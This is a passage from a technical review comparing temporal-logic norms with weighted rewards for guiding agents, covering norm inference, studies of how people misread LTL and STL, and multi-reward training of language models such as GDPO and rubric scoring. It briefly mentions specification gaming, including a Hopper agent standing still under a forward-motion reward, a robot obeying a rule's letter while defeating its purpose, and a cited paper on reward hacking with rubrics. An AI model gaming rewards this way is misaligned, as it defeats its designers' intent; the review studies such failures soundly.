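In one test of MORAL, an agent had 75 steps to rescue six people from a burning room and to use a fire extinguisher. Simulated answers favoured the run that saved more people or, if the numbers were equal, the one that spent more time at the extinguisher. After 25 answers, the agent saved 5.76 people on average and spent about 40 steps at the extinguisher. After 1,000 answers, a method that learns a single reward from comparisons alone saved 5.62 people but spent only about 12 steps at the extinguisher. The comparison isn't even, since MORAL also had 50 demonstrations of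 rescuing people and a ready-made reward for using the extinguisher.

In another test, one expert helped people and the other cleaned tiles, and both avoided breaking vases. The researchers then answered every question in favour of the run that broke more vases. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on, because both learned rewards penalised breaking them and the weights couldn't be negative. Peschl and colleagues present this as protection against malicious answers, but it would also stop a well-meaning person from using their answers to correct a bad habit that all the experts share.

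MORAL is also sensitive to careless answers. When one answer in ten was random, the agent's behaviour matched the intended priorities noticeably less well. Because MORAL combines the rewards in a weighted sum, it can't learn a compromise that lies in a non-convex part of the Pareto front, however many answers it gets.

### From behaviour to a formula

The logical counterpart of inverse reinforcement learning is norm inference, which searches for a formula that explains the demonstrations. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, judge each candidate by its length and by this score:

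violation cost of the observed behaviour − violation cost of random behaviour

Lower scores are better. The comparison with random behaviour excludes empty explanations. Suppose γ is 0.9, the demonstrator leaves the floor dirty for the first three steps, and a robot acting at random leaves it dirty forever. "Always clean" then has a penalty of 2.71 for the demonstrator and 10 for the random robot, so it scores 2.71 − 10 = −7.29. A formula that is true of all behaviour has no penalty for either and scores 0.

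The search uses genetic programming, which recombines and mutates a population of formulas and keeps the best. It returns every formula that no other beats on both score and length, and a person makes the final choice.

An agent's results can be a poor guide to its goal. In one test, the agent's goal was to be in a good state, but each attempt succeeded with a probability of 0.01. When the search used only the states the agent reached, it returned the formula "always false" in 18 of 20 runs and the correct formula, G good, in two. When it took account of the agent's actions, it found G good in all 20.

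Formulas are ambiguous as well. In a second test, a vacuuming robot followed G ((X vacuum) U roomClean), which requires it to keep vacuuming until the room is clean. The search always returned G roomClean instead, which is shorter and produces the same behaviour in that environment. The two formulas could lead to different behaviour elsewhere, for example in a house where the robot could also clean by mopping. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that a simple reward would have worked for both tests, and that inverse reinforcement learning would probably have found it faster.

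Kasenberg and colleagues then asked whether norm inference works when the demonstrator has no norms. They ran 50 trials on a 4×4 grid where moves went in the intended direction with probability 0.8. In each trial, they drew every cell's reward from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and computed the best policy. The demonstrator produced 30 runs of 30 steps, and the search looked for formulas with one proposition for each cell. A second agent followed each formula the search returned, also for 30 runs of 30 steps.

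In many cases, the second agent earned about as much reward as the demonstrator, though it had never seen the rewards. Kasenberg and colleagues relate this to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting something's behaviour by treating it as though it had beliefs and goals, whether or not it does. A simpler explanation is that the best policy on such a grid is often to go to a good cell and stay there, which "always be in this cell" describes well. The test shows that short formulas can imitate simple reward-driven behaviour.

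### From behaviour to the weights on norms

Norm inference explains everything the demonstrator does with a single formula, so it can't represent a compromise between norms. The 2018 method, inverse norm conflict resolution, takes a list of norms as given and learns their weights:

1. The learner works out the memory state of each norm's automaton at every step of the demonstrations, which turns them into trajectories in the product MDP.
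2. For each product state that the demonstrator visited, it treats every action the demonstrator took there as equally acceptable and all others as unacceptable. This is the observed policy.
3. For its current weights, it computes the expected violation cost of each action. The predicted policy takes an action with probability proportional to exp(−β × cost), so a large β means that it almost always takes the cheapest one.
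4. It measures the difference between the two policies in each visited state and adds up the differences along the run, with discounting.
5. It adjusts the weights to reduce this total, keeping them non-negative and making them add up to 1, and returns to step 3.

The measure in step 4 is relative entropy:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) log (P(a)/Q(a))

where P(a) and Q(a) are the probabilities of action a under the observed and predicted policies. If the demonstrator always goes north and the predicted policy goes north half the time, the relative entropy is log 2, or about 0.69. If the predicted policy goes north 90% of the time, it falls to about 0.11.

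Step 2 ignores how often the demonstrator took each action. If the demonstrator went north nine times and east once by mistake, the learner treats both actions as equally good. This discards the kind of information used to identify the firefighters' weights.

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method on a 3×3 grid. The agent starts in the bottom-left cell, the top-left cell is good, and the cell between them is bad. Each move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in one of the other three directions. An agent that hits a wall stays where it is. The two norms are G goodCell, with weight w₁, and G ¬badCell, with weight w₂. The ratio of the weights determines which of four patterns, or regimes, the agent's behaviour follows.

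The researchers chose one pair of weights from each regime and generated ten runs of ten steps. They gave the learner two false norms to consider, G ¬goodCell (w₃) and G badCell (w₄), whose true weights were 0.

| w₂/w₁ | Behaviour | True w₁, w₂ | Learned w₁, w₂, w₃, w₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.82 | Goes straight up through the bad cell | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.668, 0.332, 0, 0 |
| 1.82 to 9.5 | Goes around through the centre cell | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.324, 0.673, 0.002, 0 |
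| 9.5 to 14 | Takes the long way, up the right-hand side | 0.08, 0.92 | 0.082, 0.898, 0, 0.019 |
| Above 14 | Gives up on the good cell and avoids the bad one | 0.06, 0.94 | 0, 0.934, 0.066, 0 |

The agent gives up on the good cell in the last regime because, even if it tries to stay there, it has about a 0.07 chance at each step of slipping down into the bad cell.

In the first three regimes, the learned weights produced exactly the demonstrator's policy. In the first regime, this included the right action in a cell the demonstrator never visited, an advantage over copying the demonstrations.

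In the fourth, the learner found the right regime but also gave some weight to avoiding the good cell, and its policy was wrong in some states. From the bad cell, for example, the demonstrator's policy is to go up into the good cell, while the learned policy is to go right. Kasenberg and Scheutz suspect that β was too low at 150, and report that higher values give better results but take longer. The demonstrations probably also contributed, because an agent that has given up on the good cell behaves much like one that wants to avoid it.

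### Why the exact weights stay hidden

The learner can infer the weights only from the behaviour they produce. In the second regime, an agent with a ratio of 2 and an agent with a ratio of 9 follow the same policy, so no number of runs on this grid could distinguish them. The true ratio was 3, and the learner settled on about 2.1. The demonstrations are equally consistent with any ratio from 1.82 to 9.5, so the estimate of 2.1 reflects how the method fits its predictions.

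The difference matters when the agent moves to a new environment. On a grid where the best route changes at a ratio of 2.5, the learner would take a different route from the demonstrator. Demonstrations from that grid would have shown the learner that the ratio was above 2.5. For this reason, Kasenberg and Scheutz expect more varied demonstrations to give more accurate weights. They suggest that an agent could invent new moral dilemmas and ask people what they would do.

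This test shows that a learner can recover useful weights for norms from behaviour. It doesn't test whether logic can represent more than rewards, because both true norms require something to always hold, and the violation cost of such a norm is an ordinary Markovian reward. A reward of w₁ for each step in the good cell and −w₂ for each step in the bad one gives the same four regimes at the same ratios. The false norms don't change this, because each is the opposite of a true one. Giving weight to G ¬goodCell is the same as lowering the reward for the good cell, so in the fourth regime the learner in effect gave that cell a reward of −0.066. An inverse reinforcement learning method with these two features could have learned the same trade-off and would have faced the same ambiguity.

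### What the learner needs in advance

Both logical methods need the transition probabilities and a set of propositions as well as observed behaviour, and inverse norm conflict resolution also needs the norms themselves. Kasenberg and colleagues reply that inverse reinforcement learning usually needs features too, and suggest that neural networks could learn propositions from raw sensor data, with some loss of interpretability.

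The choice of propositions also affects whether a learned norm is useful elsewhere. A norm about "the bad cell" applies to any grid where someone has labelled the bad cells, but a norm about the cell in row two, column one, like those in the random-reward test, means little on another grid.

Computation is another obstacle. The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length, and norm inference took about nine hours on the vacuuming example, which has only 77 states. Inverse norm conflict resolution has the same exponential complexity as the planner it builds on, and its inventors call it impractical for real systems. Learning the norms and their weights together would be harder still, and Kasenberg (2018) left that for future work in *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains*.

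### Simpler norms and better questions

Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, say that the earlier methods were feasible only in small domains, and propose a much simpler method. If every demonstrator takes the same action in a given state, the learner treats that action as obligatory. If they take different actions, it treats all of those as permitted. It treats any action that no demonstrator takes in that state as forbidden. The learner then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to choose among the permitted actions.

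The test used a simulated supermarket where an agent has to find the shopping baskets. From 1,000 demonstrations, the learner marked a single obligatory action in 278 of the 349 positions where it had to choose. It could complete the task almost every time from the start of training, while an ordinary learner needed about 1,500 attempts to become reliable. A maximum entropy method took about 50 hours to learn a reward for the same task, though the implementation may account for some of that time.

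These "obligations" are often just efficient moves, as Scheutz and Little acknowledge. A shopper has no duty to turn left at the cheese counter, for example. A second algorithm infers more general norms by comparing complete shopping trips and identifying what changes between the places they have in common. From two trips, it inferred that a shopper must get a basket, put something in it, pay and leave, so a customer who found nothing to buy would violate the second of these norms.

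The method also assumes that actions always have their intended effect. If a shopper slipped into a position that no demonstrator had visited, the method would treat every action there as forbidden. Because the demonstrators never break a norm, the learner encounters no conflicts and learns no weights. The researchers had already set the trade-offs through a reward. They trained the basket demonstrator with 1,000 points for reaching the baskets, −1 for each other step and −50 for each violation.

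Other recent work reduces the ambiguity by choosing which trajectories to ask about. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) have a teacher label trajectories as acceptable or not. The learner lists every formula up to a certain size that fits the labels so far. It then picks two of these formulas and asks the teacher about a trajectory that satisfies only one of them. Either answer eliminates at least one formula.

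Suppose a robot must deliver each object before picking up another. After a few labels, the learner may still be considering a weaker rule, that a delivery must eventually follow every pickup. The sequence "pickup, pickup, delivery" satisfies the weaker rule but violates the correct one, so the teacher's label for it lets the learner rule out the weaker rule. In this example, the learner needed 20 labels in total, or 16 if the teacher also gave a hint in ordinary language that a delivery should follow a pickup.

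Roy and Huang tested 36 target formulas, with up to 5.1 million candidates. When the learner compared all the remaining candidates, it identified every target. After ten initial labels, it needed an average of 6.2 more if it could request labels for any sequence of events, and 2.5 more if it could request them only for sequences that were possible in a particular environment. The second task is easier partly because the learner doesn't have to distinguish between formulas that differ only on impossible sequences. It may therefore return a formula that matches the target in that environment but differs from it in another, as with the two vacuuming formulas.

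The teacher in these tests was a program that never made a mistake, whereas a person who mislabelled one trajectory could permanently eliminate the correct formula. The researchers also gave the learner the approximate length of the target formula. Each label records only whether a trajectory is acceptable, so the method can identify a rule but not how much it matters relative to another. Learning that would require queries about which of two violations is worse, much like MORAL's queries about which of two runs is better.

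## How well people understand weights and formulas

Kasenberg and Scheutz also claimed that people can interpret temporal logic more easily than reward functions. Interpreting a specification can involve explaining what it means, predicting what an agent will do under it, learning why the agent made a particular choice, or finding and fixing a mistake. In experiments, even people who work with logic often misread formulas and overlooked what the formulas allowed. But those experiments didn't test reward functions, so they don't show which representation people understand better. An agent's ability to explain a choice depends more on whether it keeps its objectives separate than on whether it states them as formulas or rewards.

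### Saying what a specification means

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) examines how well people understand LTL. The idea for the study came from a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake while explaining LTL and the audience didn't notice. The researchers first collected questions and wrong answers from 90 students on a logic course, then put the most revealing questions to three more groups, who translated formulas into English and English into formulas. Most of the questions were about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light.

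A follow-up study, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, gave similar tests to students who were new to LTL and to researchers at a symposium on temporal logic. These are the error rates from both studies:

| Group | Wrong English descriptions | Wrong formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 logic students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had met LTL before | 15% | 28% |
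| 11 logic students who reasoned aloud | 24% | 47% |
| 31 beginners, after reading a textbook | 48% | 66% |
| 24 beginners, after a lecture as well | 39% | 63% |
| 24 symposium researchers | 20% | 34% |

The first three rows come from the original study. The questions differed between the studies, and the beginners' second test was harder than their first. The symposium researchers had only 15 minutes and also had to give answers for the finite version of LTL. But every group made more mistakes when writing formulas, which designers have to do, than when reading them.

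Many of the mistakes involved "until". Half of the 57 logic students thought that "red until green" could be true if the red light stayed on forever and the green one never came on. Other students thought that red had to go off when green came on. People could easily make the first mistake with the vacuuming robot's rule about interrupting.

People also made mistakes with the "always" operator, G. The formula red → X X X red concerns only the first step, but four of the researchers read it as a rule for every step. Leaving out G was also the most common mistake when people wrote formulas. For example, batteryLow → X docked, without G in front, requires a robot to dock only if its battery is low at the very start.

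In the follow-up study, 14 people got "red is on exactly once" wrong in the same way. They wrote F (red ∧ X G ¬red), which requires red to come on at some point and stay off afterwards, but allows it to come on earlier too. A correct version is (¬red) U (red ∧ X G ¬red).

Good teaching helps people understand formulas. In 2023, students on a British university course about programming agents with temporal logic got 92% of the standard linear temporal logic (LTL) questions right. Simpler notation also helps. In *On the Understandability of Temporal Properties Formalized in Linear Temporal Logic*, Czepa and Zdun (2020) found in two experiments with 216 participants that people understood ready-made patterns, such as "A comes before B", better than LTL.

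Czepa, Amiri and colleagues had 215 people formalise rules about lending, surgery and building work. One rule required a bank's branch manager to assess a loan's risk before signing the contract. Undergraduates using LTL averaged 28% for getting the meaning right, compared with 50% for those using patterns.

Each line of a hand-written reward can be at least as easy to read as a temporal logic formula. "−5 for each step of talking over the person" is arguably clearer than G (¬robotTalks U ¬personTalks), which also requires the person to stop talking, a condition that is easy to miss. It is harder to tell how much the −5 matters, since that depends on the other rewards and their units. A reward that a neural network has learned from demonstrations has no such lines to read. A formula with well-named propositions is much easier to read than such a network, but so is a reward with well-named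 features.

Researchers often claim that temporal logic is readable without testing the claim. Lequen, Legrand-Lixon and Saulières, in *Generating Explainable Counterfactual Policies through Temporal Logic Queries*, call LTL on finite trajectories "more human-readable than reward functions" and say that this makes errors less likely, but their experiments test only whether an algorithm finds suitable policies. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret temporal logic. They found 25, none of which had tested the claim on anyone but the paper's own authors.

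### Predicting what the agent will do

Siu and colleagues then tested it themselves on 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Each question showed a position in a simple game of capture the flag and an STL specification that limited the blue team's movements. To win, blue had to reach the flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who never moved. Participants had to decide whether blue would win under every plan that satisfied the specification. They could answer that blue would always win, that it might lose, or that no plan could satisfy the specification.

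Participants got 45% of the answers right on average. Half of the specifications guaranteed a win, so someone who always answered that a win was guaranteed would have scored about 50%.

Unfamiliar symbols can't fully explain people's mistakes. Some questions showed the specification as a formula, some as indented English and some as a decision tree. People said they preferred the English, but the format didn't significantly affect their accuracy. Those who knew formal methods were somewhat more accurate, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right.

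In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to help people by having them work through examples. Their 55 participants played a similar game, but only had to say whether the specification always leads to a win. One group answered directly. The other two groups first had to draw runs that satisfied the specification, either three winning runs to support "always" or one losing run to support "not always". For one of these two groups, software rejected any run that broke the specification.

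| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Draw runs, without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Draw runs, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Drawing runs took much longer and did not clearly improve accuracy, since the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing. In the group without feedback, 34% of the runs people drew broke the specification they were supposed to satisfy.

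The task in both experiments was demanding because participants had to consider every plan that a specification allowed. They were also new to the game and had only one session. Judging a single run is easier. In Greenman and colleagues' follow-up study, the symposium researchers misjudged 8% of the runs, and the beginners misjudged 27% on their first test and 20% on their second.

Several earlier examples suggest that predicting behaviour from a reward is hard too. Hopper often learned to stand still under a reward meant to make it move forward. In the phone call example, nobody could tell whether the robot would vacuum during the call without working through the discounting and the length of the call as well as the weights. To predict what a planner with weighted norms will do, someone needs the same information and must also be able to read the formulas.

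None of these experiments fairly compared weighted formulas with rewards. A fair comparison would give two groups the same game and objectives, written as weighted formulas for one group and as rewards for the other, and ask both to predict the agent's route.

### Getting a reason for a choice

Scheutz and Little argue that agents with explicit norms can justify their actions by citing those norms, even when the norms conflict. In the broken-glass example, a robot could explain that it interrupted the phone call because someone might otherwise have stepped on the glass, and that vacuuming up the glass would have caused damage. They say an agent that learns norms implicitly, through rewards, represents only which action to choose. It can't represent a conflict between norms, so it can't give a genuine explanation of how it resolved one.

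This is a fair criticism of an agent with a single reward. Suppose the vacuuming robot puts a weight of 0.8 on cleanliness and 0.2 on quiet, and waits until the end of the phone call to remove a patch of dirt. Waiting is worth 0.72 and vacuuming immediately is worth 0.6. If the robot has only these combined values, it can report that waiting scored higher, but not that it was weighing dirt against an interruption.

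A planner that keeps the rewards separate can give the missing reason. Vacuuming at once is worth 1 for cleanliness and −1 for quiet, while waiting is worth 0.9 and 0. The robot can report that waiting reduced the cleanliness reward by 0.1 and avoided an interruption. It can also report that the two goals conflict, because vacuuming at once is better for cleanliness and waiting is better for quiet. Hayes and colleagues' robot explained in the same way why it had smashed the vase instead of risking a collision with the dog. These rewards don't have to be written by hand, since some of the methods that learn from behaviour also learn a separate reward for each value or expert.

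Temporal logic has a clearer advantage when explaining an action that depends on a past event. If a care robot stops giving care because the person withdrew consent ten steps earlier, the relevant part of the formula can be shown as the reason. A reward machine with well-labelled memory states could support the same explanation.

Lequen and colleagues combine the two representations to answer questions about what an agent could have done differently. Their method starts with an existing policy whose reward function the user doesn't know. The user writes one or more preferences as formulas, such as "eventually collect the treasure", and the method looks for alternative policies:

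1. It turns each formula into a reward machine. A goal earns 1 when the agent achieves it, and a safety rule costs 1 when the agent first breaks it.
2. It adds another reward for staying close to the original policy, worth 1 for each action that matches and −5 for each that doesn't.
3. It keeps all these rewards separate and searches for Pareto optimal policies.
4. It shows the user where each alternative departs from the original.

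In one test, an agent had to cross a grid with cliffs, and the only treasure lay next to a cliff. The user asked that the agent collect the treasure and stay away from cliffs. The method returned the original policy, a second that collected the treasure, and a third that stayed away from cliffs, but none that did both. So a system that learns from rewards can reveal that preferences conflict, provided it has a separate reward for each one.

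In another test, a waiter's original route took 27 steps and left two tables dirty at the same time. When the user asked that this never happen, the method found a route that met the request in 25 steps, so the original had been inefficient.

These alternatives show what would have to change for the agent to satisfy a preference, but they don't explain why the agent chose its original policy, because the method never learns the original reward. The method also works only in environments without randomness. The user has to write the formulas, and the beginners made mistakes on that task about two thirds of the time. Lequen and colleagues suggest using software to translate ordinary language into LTL, but someone would have to check the translation.

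One can also train an agent on a combined reward and then look for rules that explain its behaviour. Veronese, Meli and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive Logic Programming For Transparent Alignment With Multiple Moral Values*, did this with a simulated car whose priorities were pedestrians' safety, then passengers' safety, then reaching its goal. Their method learned three short rules from recorded runs. One was to drive fast towards the goal if the goal is more than one square away and any pedestrian in that direction is more than two squares away.

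The rules accounted for about 70% of the examples. A second car that followed them hit pedestrians about as rarely as the original, but it hit obstacles 0.33 times per run on average, while the original never did. None of the three rules covers obstacles, and most of these collisions seem to come from a default move the researchers added for situations that no rule covered. So an explanation learned afterwards can sound sensible but omit something the agent took into account. A planner that uses norms or separate rewards to choose its actions can report the considerations it actually used.

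### Finding and fixing a mistake

Participants in Siu and colleagues' experiment were better at recognising good specifications than at rejecting bad ones. When a specification allowed blue to lose, they were wrong more often than right. The researchers suggest that people may stop looking once they have found one plan that wins. This is a serious problem when people are relied on to check a robot's rules, because they are likely to miss the dangerous specifications.

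Drawing examples can make this worse. In Hurley and colleagues' experiment, people who wrongly approved a faulty specification were more likely to have drawn runs that satisfied it than people who rejected it. A person can draw three winning runs and still miss one that loses. One participant found a better approach, imagining a robot that was trying to get caught and checking whether the specification would stop it. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could find such runs automatically, for example by looking for ones that barely satisfy the formula.

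Some tools already help designers compare a formula with what they intended. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, which evaluates a formula and generates examples of it, so that a user can revise the formula and try again. The researchers used it to formalise dangerous driving situations from a safety standard. They say it was useful even to people with a background in logic, but they base this on their own experience rather than a controlled test.

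Other tools target known misconceptions. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) presents the LTL Tutor, which builds on the catalogue of errors from the two earlier studies. One example in the paper gives two possible meanings of x U y, only one of which requires x to become false when y becomes true. Greenman and colleagues also suggest that software could warn about suspicious formulas, such as (G green) U (G ¬green). Although this looks like "always green until always not green", it can be true only if the light is off from the start, because G green means that the light stays on forever.

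Roy and Huang's method fits these results well. It asks a person to judge, one at a time, runs that distinguish two formulas, and people judge single runs more reliably than they write formulas or consider everything a formula allows. However, one mistaken answer could lead their learner to the wrong formula.

Designers can also check rewards with examples, by writing down two runs, deciding which is better, and seeing whether it has the higher total reward. The parcel robot's reward machine gave 0.2 for each pickup and another 1 for a delivery, so picking up and abandoning six parcels earned as much as delivering one, before discounting. A designer could work this out by hand before training. As with formulas, the check works only if someone thinks of the right example.

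Once the designer has found the mistake, separate objectives make it easier to fix. The designer can correct one norm or reward without rewriting the others, although the change may still affect how the agent trades off its objectives. A single reward learned from behaviour has no obvious place to make the correction, which was part of Arnold and colleagues' argument against relying on such rewards.

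### Weights are numbers in both methods

What the vacuuming robot does at the broken glass depends on the weights of its four norms as well as the norms themselves. Injury has a weight of 40,000, and the formula next to that number doesn't make it easier to interpret. Damage to the robot has a weight of 200, so a reader could reasonably conclude that an injury is 200 times as bad. But it's hard to know whether 40,000 is the right number, or what would happen if it were lower.

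To understand the weight on injury, w, people need to see the choices it leads to. When the robot can't warn anyone, leaving the glass for one step carries a penalty of at least 1 + 0.125w, and vacuuming it up carries a penalty of 200. The robot therefore vacuums it up whenever w is above 1,592. Reducing w from 40,000 to 2,000 would not change that choice, but it could change what the robot does where the risk of injury is smaller.

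Weights can mislead people about priorities. In Neufeld and colleagues' merchant example, the merchant had to choose between reaching the market on time and avoiding danger, and the lower-ranked norm had the larger penalty. Someone who judged importance by the penalties would get the order backwards. A ranking is easier to read, but it can't represent a willingness to accept a little more of one violation to avoid much more of another. Weights on satisfaction probabilities are also fairly clear, because they set how many percentage points of one probability are worth one percentage point of another.

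### What the propositions refer to

A formula is only as clear as the detectors behind its propositions. Even for a simple-looking formula like G ¬robotDamaged, the penalty for vacuuming up the glass depends on how long "robotDamaged" stays true. Similarly, to understand "roomsClean", a reader needs to know how much dirt counts and whether one dirty room is as bad as two. The formula doesn't show these details, which are in the code that sets the propositions or in a neural network that has learned to recognise them.

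Familiar names can make this harder to notice. Siu and colleagues describe earlier studies by Rick Vinter and others of computer scientists trained in Z, a formal specification language. When a specification mentioned real things, participants tended to rely on what they already knew about those things instead of reasoning from the specification. Someone who reads "clean" will probably think of their own idea of a clean room, even if the detector measures something else.

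Detectors also make mistakes. Suppose a detector has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a dirty floor on each step, independently of other steps. Over 100 steps in a clean house, the probability of at least one false report is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A system that checks G roomsClean strictly would therefore judge most of these runs to be failures. With a reward of −1 for each dirty step, the false reports would lower the total by only 1 on average, before discounting. A violation cost with a weight of 1 would have the same effect. Rewards with named features need detectors too, but a total over many steps is less sensitive to a single error than a formula that is either true or false.

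### The spirit of a norm

A correctly written formula with perfect detectors can still miss the point of a rule. In *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, Arnold and Scheutz argue that rigid interpretation often misses a norm's purpose, and that neither logic-based nor data-based approaches to machine ethics have dealt with this problem.

Suppose the vacuuming robot must not talk while the person is on the phone. It could obey by silently vacuuming next to the person's chair, which would defeat the purpose of the rule. If the kitchen were on fire, it should break the rule and shout at once. The designer could add norms for noise and for fire, each with a weight, but similar cases would keep turning up. A reward of −5 for each step of talking over the person has the same problem.

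Lequen and colleagues describe an ambiguity in the word "always". A user who asks a robot to always stay away from cliffs might mean that it should do so as often as possible, or that a single lapse counts as failure. Their method penalises only the first lapse, so after that the preference gives the robot no reason to stay away from the edge, though most people would still want it to.

Arnold and Scheutz conclude that reinforcement learning from data is not enough to capture the spirit of a norm, and propose combining learning with common-sense inference. Their conclusion is also a reason to be cautious about how readable formulas seem, because people who read "do not talk while the person is talking" supply the purpose and the obvious exceptions themselves, and may expect the robot to do the same.

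## Mixed rewards and temporal rules in language models

Work on language models uses both methods, but usually at different stages. Developers balance several rewards while they train a model. Some researchers also check temporal rules when the trained model acts as an agent that uses tools, for example to look up an order or book a flight. Most systems that check temporal rules block actions that would break one, and hardly any weigh one rule against another.

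### Training on several rewards

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to many prompts, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers want responses that are helpful, harmless, correct and not too long, so they need several rewards. Safe RLHF, a 2023 method, trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, and used a Lagrange multiplier to keep average harm below a limit.

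More recent work generally just adds the rewards up, according to Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*. The total then goes to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm:

1. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt.
2. Each response gets a total reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each total and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's *advantage*.
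4. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

The third step can erase differences between objectives. Suppose a response earns 1 for being correct and 1 for being short, and the model writes two responses per prompt. In two such groups, the first response earns nothing. The second is short but wrong in one group, and both short and correct in the other. The totals are (0, 1) and (0, 2), but the advantages are (−0.71, 0.71) in both groups, so the model gets no extra credit for being correct as well as short.

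GDPO, the method Liu and colleagues propose, normalises each reward separately before adding:

Aₖ = (rₖ − mean(rₖ)) / std(rₖ)

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ

Here rₖ is a response's reward for objective k, and the mean and standard deviation are the group's. The advantages in the example become (−0.71, 0.71) and (−1.41, 1.41). A last step rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts so they don't grow with the number of rewards.

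Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the choice of units irrelevant. *Decomposer* (2026) explains that in a plain sum, a reward that varies a lot can dominate the others, whatever the designer intended. But under GDPO, the trade-off between objectives depends on the model's current behavior. In a group of 16 responses, a response that is too long gets a length advantage of −0.97 if half the group is too long, and −3.75 if it is the only one. The same fault counts nearly four times as much when it is rare, even though the weights are the same.

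Separate normalisation also loses some differences between responses. If two of three responses are correct but long and the third is short but wrong, the two sets of advantages cancel exactly at equal weights, although the paper describes this pattern as one that GDPO can detect.

### Why lowering a weight may do nothing

Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. They first tried to prioritize correctness by lowering the weight on length. Halving that weight changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, by no more than 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only when they cut the weight to a quarter of its original value.

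They then changed the reward so that a short answer earned credit for length only if it was also correct. These are the results on AIME:

| Training | Correct answers | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length counts only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
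| GDPO, length counts only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Liu and colleagues explain that a model optimizes the easier reward almost regardless of its weight. For example, suppose a long answer has a 0.5 chance of being right and a short one 0.3, with a weight of 1 on correctness and 0.5 on length. The short answer has an expected reward of 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, against 0.5 for the long one, and its reward stays higher until the weight on length falls below 0.2. If length counts only when the answer is correct, the short answer's expected reward drops to 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45, so the long answer has the higher expected reward with the same weights.

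The conditional reward is a threshold rule like those used for robots. It ranks any correct response above any wrong one and uses length only to choose between correct responses.

Other work has since adopted GDPO. For example, *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a search agent. Weights still have to be chosen carefully, though. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) adds up four safety rewards, three of them with adjustable weights, and reports that making one of these weights four times as large as the other two destabilised training and lowered the final scores.

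### Scoring true-or-false criteria

Correctness in mathematics is easy to check automatically, but the quality of advice or the politeness of a refusal isn't. One solution is to break quality down into plain-language statements that are true or false of a response, have a language model judge each one, and add up the results with weights. This looks like a compromise between temporal logic and reward balancing, because it expresses objectives as statements, as logic does, but trades them off with a weighted sum.

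OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) starts from a ranking of responses. For a request the model should refuse, a simplified rule gives 7 points to a short apology that says the model can't help, deducts 1 point for each fault, such as judgemental language, and gives 1 point to any response with disallowed content. An algorithm then weights the statements about a response to fit such rankings, and training combines the resulting score with a separate reward for helpfulness. Neufeld and colleagues also derived the penalties in their restraining bolts from a ranking, but they ranked norms.

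Later methods use a separate list of criteria, or *rubric*, for each prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts criteria into essential, important, optional and "pitfall" (a common mistake). *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the usual score as the total weight of the good criteria a response meets and the bad ones it avoids, divided by the total weight of all criteria.

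A rubric for a question about chest pain might give weight 5 to telling the person to call an ambulance, 3 to explaining why, 1 to being brief, and −4 to guessing at a diagnosis. A response that never mentions an ambulance but does everything else right scores (3 + 1 + 4)/13, or about 0.62. The instructions in *Rubrics as Rewards* say that omitting something essential invalidates the response, but a weighted sum can't enforce that. *V-Rubrics* (2026) adds a veto, so a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for the final answer and for all the positive criteria.

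Rubrics complement automatic checks rather than replace them. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses code to check criteria with a definite target, such as a time or an option letter, and has a model judge the rest. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining rubrics for open-ended questions with automatic checks for closed ones did better than using either alone.

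With Kasenberg and Scheutz's weighted norms, the violation cost grows with every step on which the agent sets a norm aside. A rubric criterion is instead judged true or false once, for the whole response. The expected rubric score is therefore a weighted sum of the probabilities that each criterion holds, the same form that Hahn and colleagues used for temporal formulas. A planner with weighted norms uses the weights whenever it chooses an action, while rubric weights shape the model only during training.

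Most rubric criteria also aren't temporal, because they describe one finished response. For example, whether a response "recommends an ambulance" doesn't depend on what happened earlier. But an agent that looks up accounts and issues refunds needs rules about the order of its actions.

### Checking rules against the action history

A language-model agent acts through tool calls, such as a database query containing a customer's name. A company might require the agent to verify a customer's identity before opening their account. With the "weak until" operator (W), the rule is (¬openAccount) W identityVerified.

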